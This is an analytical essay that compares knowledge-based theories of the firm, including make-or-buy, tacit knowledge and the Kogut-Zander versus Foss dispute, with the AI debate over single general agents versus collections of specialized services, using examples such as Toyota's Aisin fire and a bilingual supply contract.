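# Knowledge-based theories of the firm and the case for one AI model with many capabilities

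## The question and its terms

Knowledge-based theories of the firm, from economics and management research, explain why companies exist and why they do some kinds of work themselves and buy others. They start from know-how, or knowledge of how to do something. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, argued that companies share and transfer know-how better than markets do, and the management scholar Robert Grant built a related theory around combining it. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can build one system that does many kinds of work, or many systems that each do one kind, which Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed as a model of general intelligence. Machine-learning researchers have often found that a model trained on many tasks does better on each of them,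 which looks much like the advantage that Kogut and Zander claimed for firms. The question here is whether the similarity is close enough that one broad AI system would be cheaper than a set of separate ones.

### Make or buy

A carmaker that needs brakes can hire brake engineers, equip a plant and make them, or it can give a supplier a specification and buy the finished part. Economists call this the make-or-buy decision. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, approached it by asking why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and in a long contract it has to specify now what it will want years later. Employment avoids much of this, because a worker agrees once to follow directions within stated limits and the employer fills in the details as they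 come up. A firm then grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Coase expected firms to reach that point because managers make more mistakes, and coordinate less well, as they take on more.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explained which transactions belong inside a firm and which belong in the market. Nobody can foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. These gaps matter little for a standard part, since either party can go elsewhere, but they matter a lot when the supplier has bought tooling that fits only one customer's cars. Each side then depends on the other, and a sudden change in demand or design gives each a chance to exploit that dependence. Williamson calls this opportunism, by which he means pursuing one's own interest by deceit or by taking advantage of a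 partner who cannot leave. He predicted that firms would buy generic goods, make specialized goods subject to sudden changes themselves, and use long contracts and credible commitments for cases in between.

Some cases fall between making a part and buying it from an independent firm. In 1997 nearly every Toyota contained a small valve that controls the pressure on the rear brakes. Toyota bought it from a single source, Aisin Seiki, and kept two or three days' stock. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reports that Aisin had been a department of Toyota until 1949 and that Toyota still owned about a fifth of its shares. Nishiguchi and Beaudet do not think the shareholding accounts for so much reliance on one supplier, and also point to Aisin's record on cost, quality and delivery.

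### Know-how, tacit knowledge and codification

Coase and Williamson explain the firm mainly by the costs of dealing with other people, while a knowledge-based theory is about what those people know how to do. Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, a reprint of a 1993 article, distinguish know-how from information. In their example, the fact that a stockroom holds 100 items is information, and the rule to reorder when only 25 remain is know-how, a recipe for acting.

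This recipe fits in a sentence, but much know-how does not. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who called knowledge tacit when its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, pointed out that nobody learns to ride by studying this formula. Medical students likewise struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, a skill their teachers can demonstrate but cannot explain in words.

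Codification means putting knowledge into words, drawings, rules or code that others can use. Polanyi thought it could never be complete, because all explicit knowledge rests on the tacit knowledge of whoever applies it. Someone who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive, and the manual becomes useful only as they absorb its text into their skill.

On 1 February 1997 a fire destroyed the lines on which Aisin made brake valves for Toyota. The next day Aisin began faxing design drawings to other firms, and it also offered them technical help and salvaged tools and materials. About sixty firms took up production. Most had never made the valve, and one of them, Brother Industries, made sewing machines and had never made a car part. The first replacements came off a temporary line three days after the fire. The drawings were useful so quickly because the people who received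 them already knew how to machine metal, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet credit the recovery to capabilities that the firms around Toyota had built up through years of solving problems together. The episode is a poor guide to what such a transfer costs in ordinary times, though, because many of the helpers were losing money every day that Toyota's plants stood idle, and refusing might have lost them later orders.

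Economists have not always used the words "tacit" and "codified" with care. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) is a sceptical guide to them. One mistake is to assume that knowledge can't be written down because nobody has written it down, when people may just have had no reason to. Kogut and Zander measure know-how on scales rather than dividing it sharply into two kinds, rating how easily people can codify it, how easily they can teach it and how complex it is.

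### What a model learns and where it keeps it

Tacit knowledge long limited automation because programmers can only write down rules that someone can state. Machine learning gets around this limit. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) described this approach as building machines that learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people apply without explicitly understanding them.

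The machine in question is usually a neural network, which is a very long calculation. A sentence or a picture goes in as a list of numbers, the network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, and another list comes out, which might give the probability of each possible next word. The weights are the multipliers. Training is the procedure that sets them, and a network with a single weight is enough to show it. Let the weight w be 0.5, and let the task be to turn the input 2 into the output 3. The network produces 0.5 × 2 = 1, which misses by 2, or by 4 once squared. The training program works out how the squared error changes as w changes, which here is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. The program therefore moves w a small step upwards, say by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and the output rises to 1.8. In general the rule is

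w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error and η the size of the step. Large models apply the same rule to billions of weights at once, over a vast number of examples.

Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained model, changing its weights further with a narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand reviewed contracts. Instructions typed to a model don't change its weights, and the information in them is lost when the session ends unless another program stores it.

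Each layer of a neural network encodes the input as a list of numbers that later layers can use. Researchers call an encoding that serves several tasks a shared representation. A network that learns both to translate contracts and to flag risky clauses has to identify who owes what to whom in each case, and one encoding of that may serve both tasks. Two separate networks would each have to learn it from their own data. Sharing may not help, though, because two tasks can require opposite changes to the same weights. Developers of foundation models are betting that it helps overall. They train one model broadly on enormous quantities of text, code or images, then adapt it to many uses by fine-tuning or instructions.

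A model's weights partly resemble what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Nobody can read the rule for spotting a risky contract clause off a list of billions of numbers, just as a cyclist can't state the rule for keeping balance. But weights, unlike a machinist's skill, can be copied exactly for the price of storage and bandwidth, and this is where the parallel between firms and models is weakest. Moving only part of what a model has learned into a different model is harder, and much more like teaching.

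### One contract, prepared two ways

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or another system. An integrated agent is one AI system that performs many kinds of task itself and carries its context (the text and data it is working from) from one task to the next. Suppose a toolmaker in Leeds is selling machines to a buyer in Valencia and needs a supply contract in English, a Spanish version, and a spreadsheet of payments over five years.

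With separate services, the toolmaker sends a brief to a drafting service, the resulting draft to a translation service, and the price terms to a spreadsheet service. Each works from what it receives. The English draft contains the word "consideration", which in contract law means what each side gives in exchange. A general translation service might choose *consideración*, which means regard or thoughtfulness, where a Spanish lawyer would write *contraprestación*. The draft also lets the price rise by 3 per cent a year, and the spreadsheet calculation depends on whether the first rise applies in the first year or the second. On a base price of £100,000 a year, the fifth payment is about £115,900 if the rise starts in the first year and about £112,600 if it starts in the second. An employee or an orchestrator has to notice the question and pass on the answer. An orchestrator is the component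 that divides a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines the results.

An integrated agent asks the toolmaker about the price rise once, and the answer is still in its context when it fills in the spreadsheet. Because it wrote the clause about consideration, it also has the word's legal sense in context when it translates. But the toolmaker cannot easily swap in a better translator, and if the agent misreads the brief, the mistake is likely to run through all three documents, with no handover at which someone might catch it.

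One argument for the integrated agent is that it can never do worse overall, because it could translate exactly as the specialist would and draw on its wider context only where that helped. The economist Tracy Lewis made this argument for large firms in 1983. Williamson replied that it assumes a firm that buys its supplier would run the supplier just as before and step in only when that was profitable. But the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits towards itself, the supplier's managers may take less care of machines they no longer own, and promises to behave better are not self-enforcing. These are incentive problems among people, and they apply poorly to a set of weights. If the argument fails for AI, the reasons are more likely to be technical. A broad model may not match the specialist, or it may cost more to run on the same job.

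### Three boundaries

"One system or many" combines three questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones. The model boundary concerns whether one set of weights does all the work or several do. The process boundary concerns whether one agent is running or several. The ownership boundary concerns who owns and directs the system. This division is made for the present comparison and is not an established term in either literature. It is useful because the same system can count as one at one boundary and several at another, as the table shows.

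| Arrangement | Sets of weights | Running agents | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toolmaker trains a model and runs it as one agent that prepares the whole contract | One | One | One |
| Ten law firms each run an agent on the same licensed model | One | Ten | The developer owns the weights; ten firms direct the agents |
| One agent prepares the contract but sends the translation to another vendor's model | Two | One | Two |
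| One company trains and runs separate drafting, translation and spreadsheet systems | Three | Three | One |

Agents running on the same model don't automatically share everything they learn. The agents at the ten law firms have identical know-how in their weights, more alike than any ten lawyers' could be, but each works for a different firm. What one agent learns about its client's fee arrangements stays in its own context unless somebody passes it on, which would get the firms into serious trouble.

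Something similar happens in human organizations. When Toyota turned a department into Aisin in 1949, the ownership boundary moved, but the workers' know-how probably changed little that day. The theories of Coase, Williamson, Kogut and Zander all concern ownership. Experiments that train one network on many tasks provide evidence about the model boundary, and comparisons of one agent with a team provide evidence about the process boundary. An argument that starts from why firms exist and ends with a single AI agent therefore needs evidence linking the ownership boundary to each of the other two.

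### Four costs

We can compare the arrangements by four costs. The cost of creating knowledge covers, for a brake maker, years of design and testing, and for an AI developer, the data, computation and staff time that go into the weights. Transfer cost is the cost of enabling a recipient to use knowledge that someone else has. It is seldom zero between people. Kogut and Zander cite David Teece's study of 27 technology transfers, in which it ran from 2 to 59 per cent of a project's total cost. Integration cost is the cost of using several pieces of knowledge together on one task, as when a brake has to suit the weight of a particular car, or when the spreadsheet has to agree with the clause on price rises. Running cost is wages and machine time in a plant, and the computation for each piece of work in an AI system. That computation usually increases with the size of the model, so a broad model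 may be an expensive way to do a simple job.

These costs grow with different things. Let K be the cost of creating the knowledge, T the cost of transferring it to each of N recipients, and I and R the costs of integration and running for each of Q tasks. The average cost of a task is then

(K + N·T) / Q + I + R.

The costs of creating and transferring knowledge fall per task as the volume of work grows, while the costs of integrating it and running the models do not. At high volume, a small saving on each use can therefore matter more than a large saving on training. The comparison also assumes that the arrangements do equally good work. Where they do not, it must also include the difference in quality.

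The formula excludes the contracting costs that Coase and Williamson described. Those costs arise when work crosses an ownership boundary, so a company that owns all its AI systems can avoid most of them while still incurring the other four. Kogut and Zander claim that differences in the cost of moving knowledge would be enough to determine what a firm makes and what it buys, even if nobody ever cheated.

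## The claim that firms exist to share knowledge, and whether it needs opportunism

In 1992 Kogut and Zander tried to explain both why firms exist and where a particular firm's boundary falls, without appealing to opportunism. Their theory explains boundaries much better than it explains existence, and most of the dispute that followed concerns this difference.

### Know-how in the way people cooperate

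Kogut and Zander apply their distinction between information and know-how to organizations. Knowing who knows what is information, while knowing how to organize a research team is know-how, and no one on the team needs to have all of it. In an operating theatre, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each have skills they could take to another hospital, but they also have habits of timing and signalling that work only with each other.

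On this view, individuals hold knowledge, but some of it also lies in the regular ways members of a group cooperate. If knowledge existed only in individual heads, a company could change what it was good at by changing its staff, and hiring new people doesn't have that effect. The observation is fair, but it proves less than it might seem to, because newcomers may just be learning the local habits one by one from their colleagues. A company that replaced everybody in the same week would probably lose those habits altogether. The observation also leaves open how far the habits reach, since a surgeon may share them with someone at another hospital with whom she has operated for years.

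People who work together repeatedly come to share terms, procedures and assumptions, which makes it cheaper for them to pass know-how to each other. Peter Buckley and Mark Casson, two economists who studied multinational companies, had already noted in 1976 that people from dissimilar backgrounds misunderstand each other and have to spend money on checking. They treated this as a limit on how far a company could spread. Kogut and Zander argued that misunderstanding is just as costly when one company sells technology to another, so a company that communicates better internally than with outsiders has a reason to expand. They also pointed out that the transfer costs David Teece measured fell with each repeat and with the recipient's experience. These were costs of codifying and teaching, and had no obvious connection with legal fees or leaks of the technology.

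### A boundary without opportunism

Suppose a company has developed a new process and can either move it to its own subsidiary or license it to another firm. Using it in the subsidiary is worth V, and teaching the subsidiary costs T. Licensing is worth V′, and teaching the licensee costs T′. Let H be the expected loss from the licensee's opportunism, including the lawyers the company hires to prevent it. The company should choose the subsidiary if

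V − T > V′ − T′ − H.

Economists who explained multinationals by market failure emphasised H, the expected loss to opportunism. Kogut and Zander observed that the inequality can hold when H is zero, and that the usual argument is therefore "overdetermined". Suppose both routes are worth £10 million before teaching costs. If it costs £1 million to teach the subsidiary and £3 million to teach the licensee, the subsidiary is £2 million better even if the licensee is perfectly honest. If the licensee has long experience with similar processes and costs only £500,000 to teach, licensing is better unless the company expects to lose more than £500,000 to opportunism. Kogut and Zander don't deny that opportunism exists, and their argument doesn't require them to. They claim that it often doesn't decide which route is better.

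Kogut and Zander also found the extra assumption unnecessary in other people's research. Charles Hill, Peter Hwang and Chan Kim had argued in 1990 that a licensee may lack the tacit know-how to turn a blueprint into a successful product, and concluded that a company saves on transaction costs by setting up a subsidiary instead. Kogut and Zander call that conclusion superfluous, because if the company can make the transfer more efficiently itself, that is reason enough to do so.

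The theory predicts that know-how tends to stay inside the firm when it is complex and hard to codify or teach, while companies more readily license what they can write down. Kogut and Zander reported support for this prediction in 82 transfers of Swedish manufacturing technology. In each case, the comparison is between two companies with their particular skills, not between a company and an abstract market.

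This makes the prediction quite strong and narrow. The subsidiary is easy to teach because its engineers already share terms and habits with the parent company's engineers. The inequality assumes these shared terms and habits, so it cannot explain why the people who share them also have the same owner.

### Growth by recombination, and the danger of imitation

Kogut and Zander use the phrase "combinative capabilities" for a firm's ability to learn new skills by recombining the ones it has. New ways of cooperating are hard to acquire, so a firm grows by building on the relationships its people already have, and its past work tends to predict what it can do next. A maker of sewing machines has people who can fit small motors to fast, precise mechanisms, and others who know what small clothing workshops need. They could probably design an embroidery machine, but they would find it much harder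 to run a bank, even with some bankers on the staff.

Kogut and Zander compare this accumulated knowledge to an option, a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. If demand for embroidery grows, the company can enter the market quickly, and if it doesn't, the company has lost little. A company's boundaries therefore depend on its history, so two companies that face the same prices and suppliers today may sensibly make different parts for themselves because they learned different things twenty years ago. In Williamson's theory, boundaries depend mostly on the transaction and much less on the company's past.

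To open a second plant, a company has to teach a new workforce what the old one knows, so it writes manuals, standardizes drawings and trains instructors. This also makes the process easier for competitors to copy. Kogut and Zander call this a paradox and argue that a firm can deter imitators by innovating, so that what they copy is already out of date. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) add that this strategy has a drawback. Because codifying knowledge is valuable in competition, firms come to favour ways of organizing that suit it, and these do not work well in every market. Zander and Kogut regard this as a critical limit on a firm's expansion.

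A company may partly escape this problem by codifying its know-how in terms that only its own people follow easily. Kogut and Zander cite a 1984 study by William Davidson and Donald McFetridge, who found that companies with experience of internal transfers went on to make more of them, and that past transfers also encouraged transfers to unaffiliated firms. Kogut and Zander suggest that a company that transfers know-how internally codifies it in such private terms, while one that has paid to codify it for licensees can go on licensing cheaply. If so, the codes that make a firm's know-how cheap to transfer depend partly on investment, and a company can choose to invest in codes that outsiders share.

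The danger of imitation also shows how much Kogut and Zander's theory still relies on self-interest, although it leaves out opportunism. A rival who studies a published manual and builds a better plant hasn't deceived anyone or exploited anyone's dependence. He still threatens the firm, but he wouldn't if he willingly paid for whatever he learned.

### Grant's firm of specialists

In *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, Grant (1996) locates knowledge in individuals. He sees the firm as an institution for integrating what its specialists know, and its main job as applying knowledge rather than creating it. Most of the article is about how firms coordinate these specialists. Another 1996 article, *Prospering in dynamically-competitive environments*, treats the integration of individuals' specialized knowledge as the essence of organizational capability.

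Kogut and Zander think a firm is good because its members can easily pass know-how to one another. Grant thinks it is good because they can use their know-how together, which may involve sharing very little of it. If a pump company's metallurgist taught its hydraulics engineer everything she knew about steel, they'd both lose years they could have spent getting better at their own subjects. It is enough for her to tell him the load at which the shaft will crack, and for him to believe her. If she resigns, Grant's account implies that most of what she knew leaves with her, while Kogut and Zander's implies that the company keeps at least the working habits she shared with her colleagues.

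Grant's thesis implies that two stages of production belong in one firm if the people at the later stage need the knowledge used at the earlier one, and that they can be in separate firms if the later stage needs only the product. The pump company can buy ordinary bearings from a catalogue that lists their size, load and speed, because its engineers don't need to know how to harden bearing steel. In an unusual pump, the load on the bearing may depend on the shape of the housing, and the housing on the size of the bearing, so somebody has to use knowledge of bearings and of housings at the same time.

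The two theories seem to conflict over ordinary bearings, but they are compatible because they concern different needs. Kogut and Zander's prediction is about a bearing maker that wants somebody else to be able to make its bearings, while Grant's is about a customer who wants to use them. Hardening steel may involve a lot of tacit know-how, which on Kogut and Zander's account should stay inside a firm because it is hard to teach. The pump company can still buy the bearings without any trouble, because know-how can be very cheap to buy when it is already built into a product.

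### Foss's objection

The economist Nicolai Foss (1996), in *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, argued that Kogut and Zander, and an earlier article by Kathleen Conner, had not produced a distinct theory of why firms exist. He thought nobody could explain much about why they exist without a notion such as opportunism or moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. He accepted that knowledge-based theories, properly interpreted, could help to explain firms' boundaries and internal organization.

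Suppose that ten machinists share terms, working habits and a feel for each other's methods. They could rent a workshop together, each bringing his own lathe, agree on rules and invoice each other. They would have every advantage of shared know-how without any of them being an employee. To explain why one of them ends up employing the other nine, we have to add something, such as a machinist who works carelessly when nobody can trace the fault to him, or an owner of the only boring mill who holds out for a larger share whenever a big order comes in. Foss's point is that this addition, rather than the shared know-how, explains why the firm exists.

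One of Kogut and Zander's own examples supports his argument. They noted that Italy invested strikingly little abroad for a rich country, and guessed that this was because its know-how rested on close ties within industrial and regional networks. This is the kind of social know-how they describe, held in common habits and hard to move, but such networks can link businesses with many different owners.

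Foss goes too far, though, if he means that the missing element must be an incentive problem. Ten independent machinists who deal in pairs have 45 relationships to arrange. If one of them employs the others, there are only nine. A single set of house rules would also reduce the number, but somebody would have to amend the rules whenever a new kind of order arrived. These are Coase's costs of using the market, and they arise even among honest people. So explaining why firms exist takes something besides shared knowledge, and the ordinary cost of reaching agreement is a candidate.

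### Direction and disagreement

Conner and Prahalad (1996), in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm*, answered the objection by assuming there is no opportunism, to see whether knowledge alone could explain why firms exist. They still assumed that people can take in and think through only so much, so even honest people know different things and can't remove all of the difference by talking. They argue that the way two people organize their work affects whose knowledge they use, and therefore what they produce.

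A designer believes that a heavy ink will make the paper curl, and the printer, who has run similar jobs, doubts it. Neither can prove the other wrong before the deadline. If the printer is an independent contractor, he will probably follow his own judgement unless she persuades him. If he works for her, he has agreed to follow reasonable directions and will change the paper even though he thinks she is wrong. Employment is better when her judgement is better across the jobs they'll do together, and contracting is better when his is. Conner and Prahalad also maintain that this difference in judgement can matter more than the risk of opportunism. On that reasoning, a company might buy from a specialist whose judgement it needs, despite some risk that he will exploit the company.

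Harold Demsetz had made a related argument in 1988, in *The Theory of the Firm Revisited*. Learning takes time and effort, so it is often easier for someone who knows a subject to direct others than to teach them. A chemist can tell a plant operator in one sentence to hold a tank at 180 degrees for an hour, while explaining why might take a year of evening classes. Directing is easier here even though nobody cheats or is suspected of wanting to.

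This does not mean that the chemist and the operator must have the same employer. Patients take pills on a doctor's instructions without knowing much pharmacology, and builders follow the drawings of an architect who works for another firm. Demsetz's saving occurs in both cases without a shared employer. Employment has the advantage when the directions are too numerous or unpredictable to list beforehand, but that is Coase's argument about open-ended contracts again.

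Foss (1996), in *More Critical Comments on Knowledge-Based Theories of the Firm*, objected that Conner and Prahalad identify the firm with the employment contract and neglect the ownership of assets. Companies direct people, but they also own machines, patents, buildings and customer lists. A printer who owned his press could agree to take the designer's orders for a year. He would then differ from an employee largely in that he could take the press with him when he left. Between honest people this matters fairly little, since neither would use control of the press to force better terms from the other. So assuming honesty makes Conner and Prahalad's argument simpler, but it also removes one of the main reasons to care who owns the assets and leaves ownership mostly unexplained.

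### Identity

In *What Firms Do?*, Kogut and Zander (1996) took up the hardest question, which is why knowledge should change sharply at a firm's boundary when a network of firms might hold it too. Specialization raises productivity, but specialists find it harder to understand and coordinate with each other. Kogut and Zander argue that people who identify with the same firm learn common rules of procedure, which help them coordinate and learn across specialities. In their account, a firm's boundary is therefore psychological as well as physical.

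Kogut and Zander also ask whether economists have cause and effect the wrong way round. Perhaps people suspect outsiders of opportunism because a boundary separates them, rather than bringing work inside the firm because outsiders are opportunistic. When a colleague sends a part two days late, we assume he's overworked, but when a supplier does it, we may think he's favouring a bigger customer. If so, the boundary partly produces the opportunism, or at least the suspicion of it, that economists use to explain the boundary.

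A shared identity also limits what a firm can do. People who share one expect fair and consistent treatment, so a firm cannot adopt every combination of practices that would be technically efficient. A company that prides itself on paying everyone on the same scale could have trouble employing a few currency traders on enormous bonuses, but it can buy the same service from a bank without upsetting anyone. This implies that a firm's boundary can depend on what its members regard as belonging together, even without opportunism or difficulty in teaching.

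Foss replied that this explains firms by people's preference for firms, which he does not consider an economic explanation. This seems right about part of the argument. Kogut and Zander do appeal to a longing to belong, and if people simply like working in firms, it is no surprise that firms exist. But easier communication is a saving whatever people's tastes. The better objection is that people can identify with a profession, a town or a long project as strongly as with their employer, and Kogut and Zander's argument does not clearly rule out the same saving in those cases.

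Kogut and Zander's discussion of the prisoners' dilemma brings opportunism back in. Police question two suspects separately. If both keep quiet, each gets one year. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, so both confess and get five years instead of one. They see this as a problem of people lacking social knowledge and a shared identity. But even if the suspects could talk, each would still gain by confessing if he cared only about his own sentence. A shared identity would help if it made each care about the other or expect loyalty from him. In that case it works by preventing self-interested behaviour, so the theory depends on people being prone to such behaviour without it.

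### A compromise based on the problem

Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger's *A Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm* (2004) starts from the problem that people are trying to solve. Markets handle a problem well when each specialist can work on one part and sell the result without learning what the others know. In other problems, the parts affect each other so much that specialists have to exchange knowledge while they search for a solution. Self-interest then interferes, because someone who reveals an idea may lose control of it, and each specialist would like the solution to depend on his own expertise. Nickerson and Zenger expect firms to handle these problems better than markets do, sometimes with a manager directing the search and, when the parts interact most, with a group that shares enough knowledge to reach a consensus.

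This account uses knowledge to explain how much exchange a problem requires, and opportunism to explain why a market struggles to provide it. That is a sensible division of labour, and it gives testable predictions about firm boundaries. It also supports much of Foss's case that a knowledge-based theory needs opportunism. Foss did not think incentives explained everything, though. In a paper with Langlois, he regards the economics of contracts and incentives as a major advance but criticizes its one-sided focus on conflicts of incentive.

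### Two honest engineers

Suppose Amara works for a company that makes pumps and Jonas works for a separate company that makes the motors. A new pump shakes badly at one speed, and neither can fix it alone, because the shaking depends on the pump's housing and the motor's rotor together. Neither they nor their companies will lie, hide anything or take advantage of the other side's dependence, but the companies still have separate profits. We can then ask, for each thing that makes the work expensive, whether having one owner for both companies would make it cheaper.

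At first the engineers misunderstand each other because she measures vibration by its peak and he uses a kind of average, the root mean square. For a smooth, regular vibration, the root mean square is about 29 per cent lower, so his 4 millimetres a second is her 5.7. They lose days before anyone notices. Suppose they need 15 working days to learn each other's terms and test methods, and that this saves four days on every later problem. They will have recovered that time by the fourth problem. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how many problems they will solve together, not on whether one company owns the other. If the pump company had bought the motor company last month, the engineers would still need those 15 days.

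They have to show each other some of what they know. Amara can hear when a bearing is about to fail. Jonas needs to stand next to her at a test bench until he can hear it too, which takes as long under one owner as under two.

Then they disagree in good faith. She wants to stiffen the housing, he wants to rebalance the rotor, and there's time to try only one. This is the kind of case Conner and Prahalad have in mind, and a common boss could settle it. But the companies could instead agree that the pump maker decides questions about vibration, because it answers to the customer. Such an agreement works for familiar disputes, but a boss has the advantage when a dispute is about something nobody anticipated.

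Jonas's solution works, but it adds £20 to the cost of each motor and saves £30 on each pump. A single owner would make the change and gain £10 a unit. Two companies have to find out both figures, agree a payment between £20 and £30, and amend the supply contract. On an order of 500 pumps the change is worth £5,000, so if the extra paperwork and meetings cost £8,000, the companies will sensibly leave the pump as it is, even though everybody has been honest. Common ownership can remove this extra cost, so its advantage here doesn't depend on opportunism. A lasting relationship can also remove much of the cost, for instance through a standing rule that the companies split the net saving from any change. Common ownership may not remove all of it, since two divisions with separate budgets may need the same meetings.

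The best argument for a single owner is that Jonas cannot help learning from Amara. A year later, he designs a motor for a rival pump maker and uses something she showed him about housings, perhaps without remembering where he learned it. He has not knowingly broken a promise. Such use is hard to price or even detect. If one company owned both businesses, it would benefit wherever within them the idea was used, although Jonas could still resign and take the idea with him. Two separate companies might accept such leaks if they expected them to be about equal in both directions over the years, but that is much less likely when one also sells to the other's competitors.

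So the costs of misunderstanding and of teaching call for a lasting relationship, but common ownership is only one way to get it. Toyota and its suppliers did it another way, though Toyota's shares in Aisin complicate the example. Common ownership has a clearer advantage when unforeseen disagreements arise, when small changes shift costs from one side to the other, and when know-how spreads unnoticed. Honest people would face all three problems, which counts in favour of Conner and Prahalad. But only the third has much to do with how tacit the know-how is, and the first two are close to what Coase described in 1937.

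If the companies can be dishonest, the 15 days become a risk. What each engineer has learned about the other's methods is worth little with any other partner, so the companies come to depend on each other in the way that worried Williamson. The harder the know-how is to codify and teach, the more time the engineers must spend learning from each other, and the more each company has to lose. A company that keeps complex know-how in-house may therefore do so both to make it easier to share and to protect itself from opportunism.

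This makes the theories hard to tell apart by watching what companies do. Kogut and Zander's inequality correctly shows that if one firm can learn something more easily than another, that difference alone can determine which of them should do the work. But they have not shown that people who learn easily from one another need a common owner, and comparing subsidiaries with licensees cannot show this if the licensees are mostly strangers. A better test would compare subsidiaries with independent partners who have worked together for just as long.

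## The dispute over unified AI agents and separate AI services

AI researchers disagree about whether tasks that use the same knowledge need a single system, which is their version of the question Kogut and Zander left open about common ownership. The debate took its present form in January 2019, when Drexler published his report on AI services. Writers on advanced AI had usually imagined one general agent that could do any kind of work. Drexler thought a large collection of services could do everything such an agent could, as long as it could develop new services. He was partly concerned with safety, since people can check what services send each other more easily than what goes on inside one huge network. His claims about cost don't depend on how dangerous a general agent would be.

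### Drexler's case for services

A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. They can learn these subjects separately and at the same time, because a chemist needs very little accounting to learn chemistry. Whoever coordinates the company needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler expects the same of machine learning. He argues that separate systems can learn bodies of knowledge in parallel when these depend little on one another, and that merging the systems' daily work would also bring little benefit. A single system that did everything would still need much the same division of labour hidden inside it.

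People have a reason to specialize that networks lack, though. One person can study only one thing at a time, while thousands of processors can work through different examples at once and update the same weights. Drexler himself cites research showing that developers can usefully spread training over more processors as the task gets more complex. So the need to learn in parallel is a weak reason for separate networks, and the independence of the subjects matters more. If learning chemistry doesn't help a network learn accounting, training one network on both saves nothing. That removes the main reason to merge them, but it isn't by itself a reason against merging.

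Drexler also points to a translation system at Google in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. During training, the small networks came to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning, although the engineers had not assigned them specialties. He takes this as a sign that division of labour is efficient even in a task that looks indivisible, and he is probably right. But the engineers trained all these networks together as parts of one model, and none could translate a sentence alone, so the example is poor evidence that separately built services would do as well.

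Translation is also his example of a narrow task that needs broad knowledge. A good translator has to know about sport, technical subjects and why people do things, yet the job is only to turn one text into another. Drexler concludes that a system can have extensive knowledge of the world without having a broad job. This seems right, but it counts against his claim that bodies of knowledge depend little on one another. If the drafting, translation and spreadsheet services that prepare the toolmaker's contract all need a good general knowledge of business, their developers will pay for much the same knowledge three times. Drexler does not want rigid divisions between subjects, and expects a module for translating chemistry textbooks to do better if it can draw on one trained on mathematics. He also mentions that Google trained one network on twelve language pairs, using no more weights than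 for a single pair, and got results reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Both points favor sharing knowledge, and they support a broad model at least as much as a set of services.

His remaining argument is that services can share know-how by using one another, so training a service for one customer also trains it for everyone with a similar task. A self-driving car may rarely meet a child chasing a ball into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds. If the car can call on a separate service that predicts how people behave, it benefits from what that service's developers learned in places where the car never goes. Drexler calls this reuse a powerful form of transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another.

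A system could find the right service by representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, with each task's list close to those of the services that suit it. A request to check a Spanish lease would be close to services that handle Spanish and services that handle leases. The Chinese retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If no service were close enough, another service would train a new one.

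This kind of transfer takes very little effort, for the same reason that the pump company can buy bearings from a catalogue. It works less well when the parts have to suit each other, as in the unusual pump, because finding specialists quickly doesn't make their work fit together.

### The case for one system

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Ngo (2019) accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he doubted that the services would stay competitive once such a system existed. He argued that people use mostly the same faculties for most tasks, and that if many services also need the same faculties, unifying them would be cheaper. A unified system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would also save its developers from training a new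 service for each one.

Ngo's other objection is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed through conversations and reading, and that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Nickerson and Zenger described a similar problem when they argued that specialists must exchange knowledge as they search for a solution. Ngo's view allowed for advanced AI to have parts, but he thought that parts and connections designed by people, or even just understandable to them, would be outcompeted by ones that emerged from training. He added that if any useful computation inside a system counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one.

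Something also has to combine the services. Ngo thought that a system able to do this for arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and so would have much in common with the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. He expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo wrote, their disagreement is about how well such a coordinator would compete. Drexler's example of a chemical company suggests that coordination takes little specialist knowledge, but neither he nor Ngo measured how much it takes.

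Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report adds an argument from the history of machine learning. Engineers used to build many AI systems in stages, for example with one program to find the edges in a picture and another to recognize objects from them. In end-to-end learning, they train the whole system at once on the final result. For the toolmaker's contract, this would mean scoring the finished documents and adjusting all the weights that helped produce them, so a mistake in the Spanish version could change how the system encodes the English draft. Shah observed that end-to-end learning had prevailed over building in stages in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computation, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computation, data and model capacity grew.

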